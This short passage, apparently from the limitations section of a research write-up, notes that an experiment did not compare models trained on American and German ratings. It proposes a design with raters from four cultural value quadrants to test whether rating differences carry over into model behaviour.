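The experiment didn't compare models trained on American and German ratings. A version with raters and human judges from all four value quadrants, and equal amounts of data from each, could show whether cultural differences in ratings carry over into the finished model's behaviour.
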